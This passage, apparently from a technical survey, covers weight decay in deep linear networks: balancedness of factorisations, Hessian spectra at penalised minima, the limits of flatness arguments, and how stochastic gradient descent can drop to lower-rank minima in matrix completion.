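which is about $1.75\,\mu^{3/4}$ at depth 3. (If the layers have different penalties, $\mu$ is their geometric mean.) As long as no mode that the network is wide enough to learn has this strength, every critical point is a local minimum or a strict saddle. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient descent from random weights almost always reaches a local minimum. Weight decay thus removes the non-strict saddles for almost every $\mu$, but the local minimum that training reaches may have too low a rank. At depth 2 the problem does not arise, because every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle.

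### Balance, and what remains of the flatness argument

In *Regularization Implies balancedness in the deep linear network*, Lindsey and Menon (2025) prove that, for square layers and any fixed end-to-end matrix of full rank, the factorisations with the smallest penalty (the sum of squared weights) are exactly the balanced ones. This result does not use a target. They also study a flow that reduces the penalty while keeping the end-to-end matrix fixed. Under this flow, each difference $W_kW_k^T-W_{k+1}^TW_{k+1}$ shrinks as $e^{-2t}$.

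Under ordinary gradient flow with weight decay, the same differences shrink as $e^{-2\mu t}$, regardless of the data. If $\mu=0.01$, they halve about every 35 units of time. With this penalty, the scalar network with target 1 drifts from the sharp fit at $(4,\,1/4)$ towards equal weights, where the sharpness is about 2.

Nonlinear networks with ReLU or other homogeneous activations satisfy a weaker form of balance, in which neighbouring layers have equal norms but not necessarily equal singular values. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows that the norms are equal at every local minimum of the penalised loss, once the biases are counted.

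Balance also fixes the curvature. At any nonzero minimum of the penalised scalar network, all the weights have the same absolute value $w$, and the Hessian has the eigenvalues

$$2\mu\ \ (L-1\text{ times})\qquad\text{and}\qquad L\,w^{2L-2}-(L-2)\mu .$$

Kamber and Parhi proved that the spectrum is the same at every global minimum, for all but two values of the target. They also state the formula for zero minima, but there it would give a negative eigenvalue at depth 3 or more, when the eigenvalues are actually all $\mu$. Their conclusion that the spectrum is constant still holds.

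With $m=1$, $L=2$ and $\mu=0.1$, for example, the only minima are two points with $w^2=0.9$, and the Hessian has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2 at both. These two points replace the hyperbola of minima that exists without the penalty.

The same is true of matrix networks with wide enough layers and a unique best end-to-end matrix. Any two balanced factorisations of that matrix differ only by rotations and reflections of the hidden units, which change neither the penalised loss nor the Hessian's eigenvalues. Kamber and Parhi derived a lower bound on the Hessian trace at these minima and left open whether a flat minimum attains it. All global minima have the same trace, so either all of them attain the bound or none does.

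If training with weight decay has converged to a global minimum, flatness cannot explain why the optimiser reached that one rather than another, as it is commonly used to do, because all the global minima are equally sharp. The rescaling objection no longer applies either, since rescaling the layers away from balance raises the penalised loss. Flatness can still distinguish between local minima of different rank, and between networks that have not converged. With $\mu=0.0001$ the imbalance takes about 3,500 units of time to halve, so a network may fit its data long before the penalty has balanced its layers.

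### Noise and the local minima of different rank

In matrix completion, a penalised deep network can have local minima that fit the observed entries with too high a rank. Gradient descent from random weights can end at any of them. Wang and Jacot prove that, with a small enough penalty and small enough steps, stochastic gradient descent can move from the neighbourhood of a higher-rank minimum to that of a lower-rank one but never back.

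The rank drops when training, by chance, draws entries from only $r$ columns for long enough that the penalty shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero. At depth 3 or more, the gradient of the data loss on a tiny singular value is weaker than the decay, so the lost modes do not return. Since this applies to every rank from 1 upwards, training for too long would eventually leave a matrix of rank 1 or less, even if fitting the data requires a higher rank.

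Wang and Jacot used a strong penalty and large steps to make such moves visible in a 2×2 completion problem. A depth-3 network fell to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. When they trained copies of it with a weak penalty, only those copied after the fall recovered the missing entry. In a harder version of the problem, all five depth-4 networks fell to rank 1 within 5,000 steps, but none of the five depth-3 networks did. Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the expected wait can be "absurdly large" at ordinary settings. Their proof also requires drawing entries independently at each step. Most training runs instead go through the whole dataset in shuffled order, which limits how long one group of columns can dominate.
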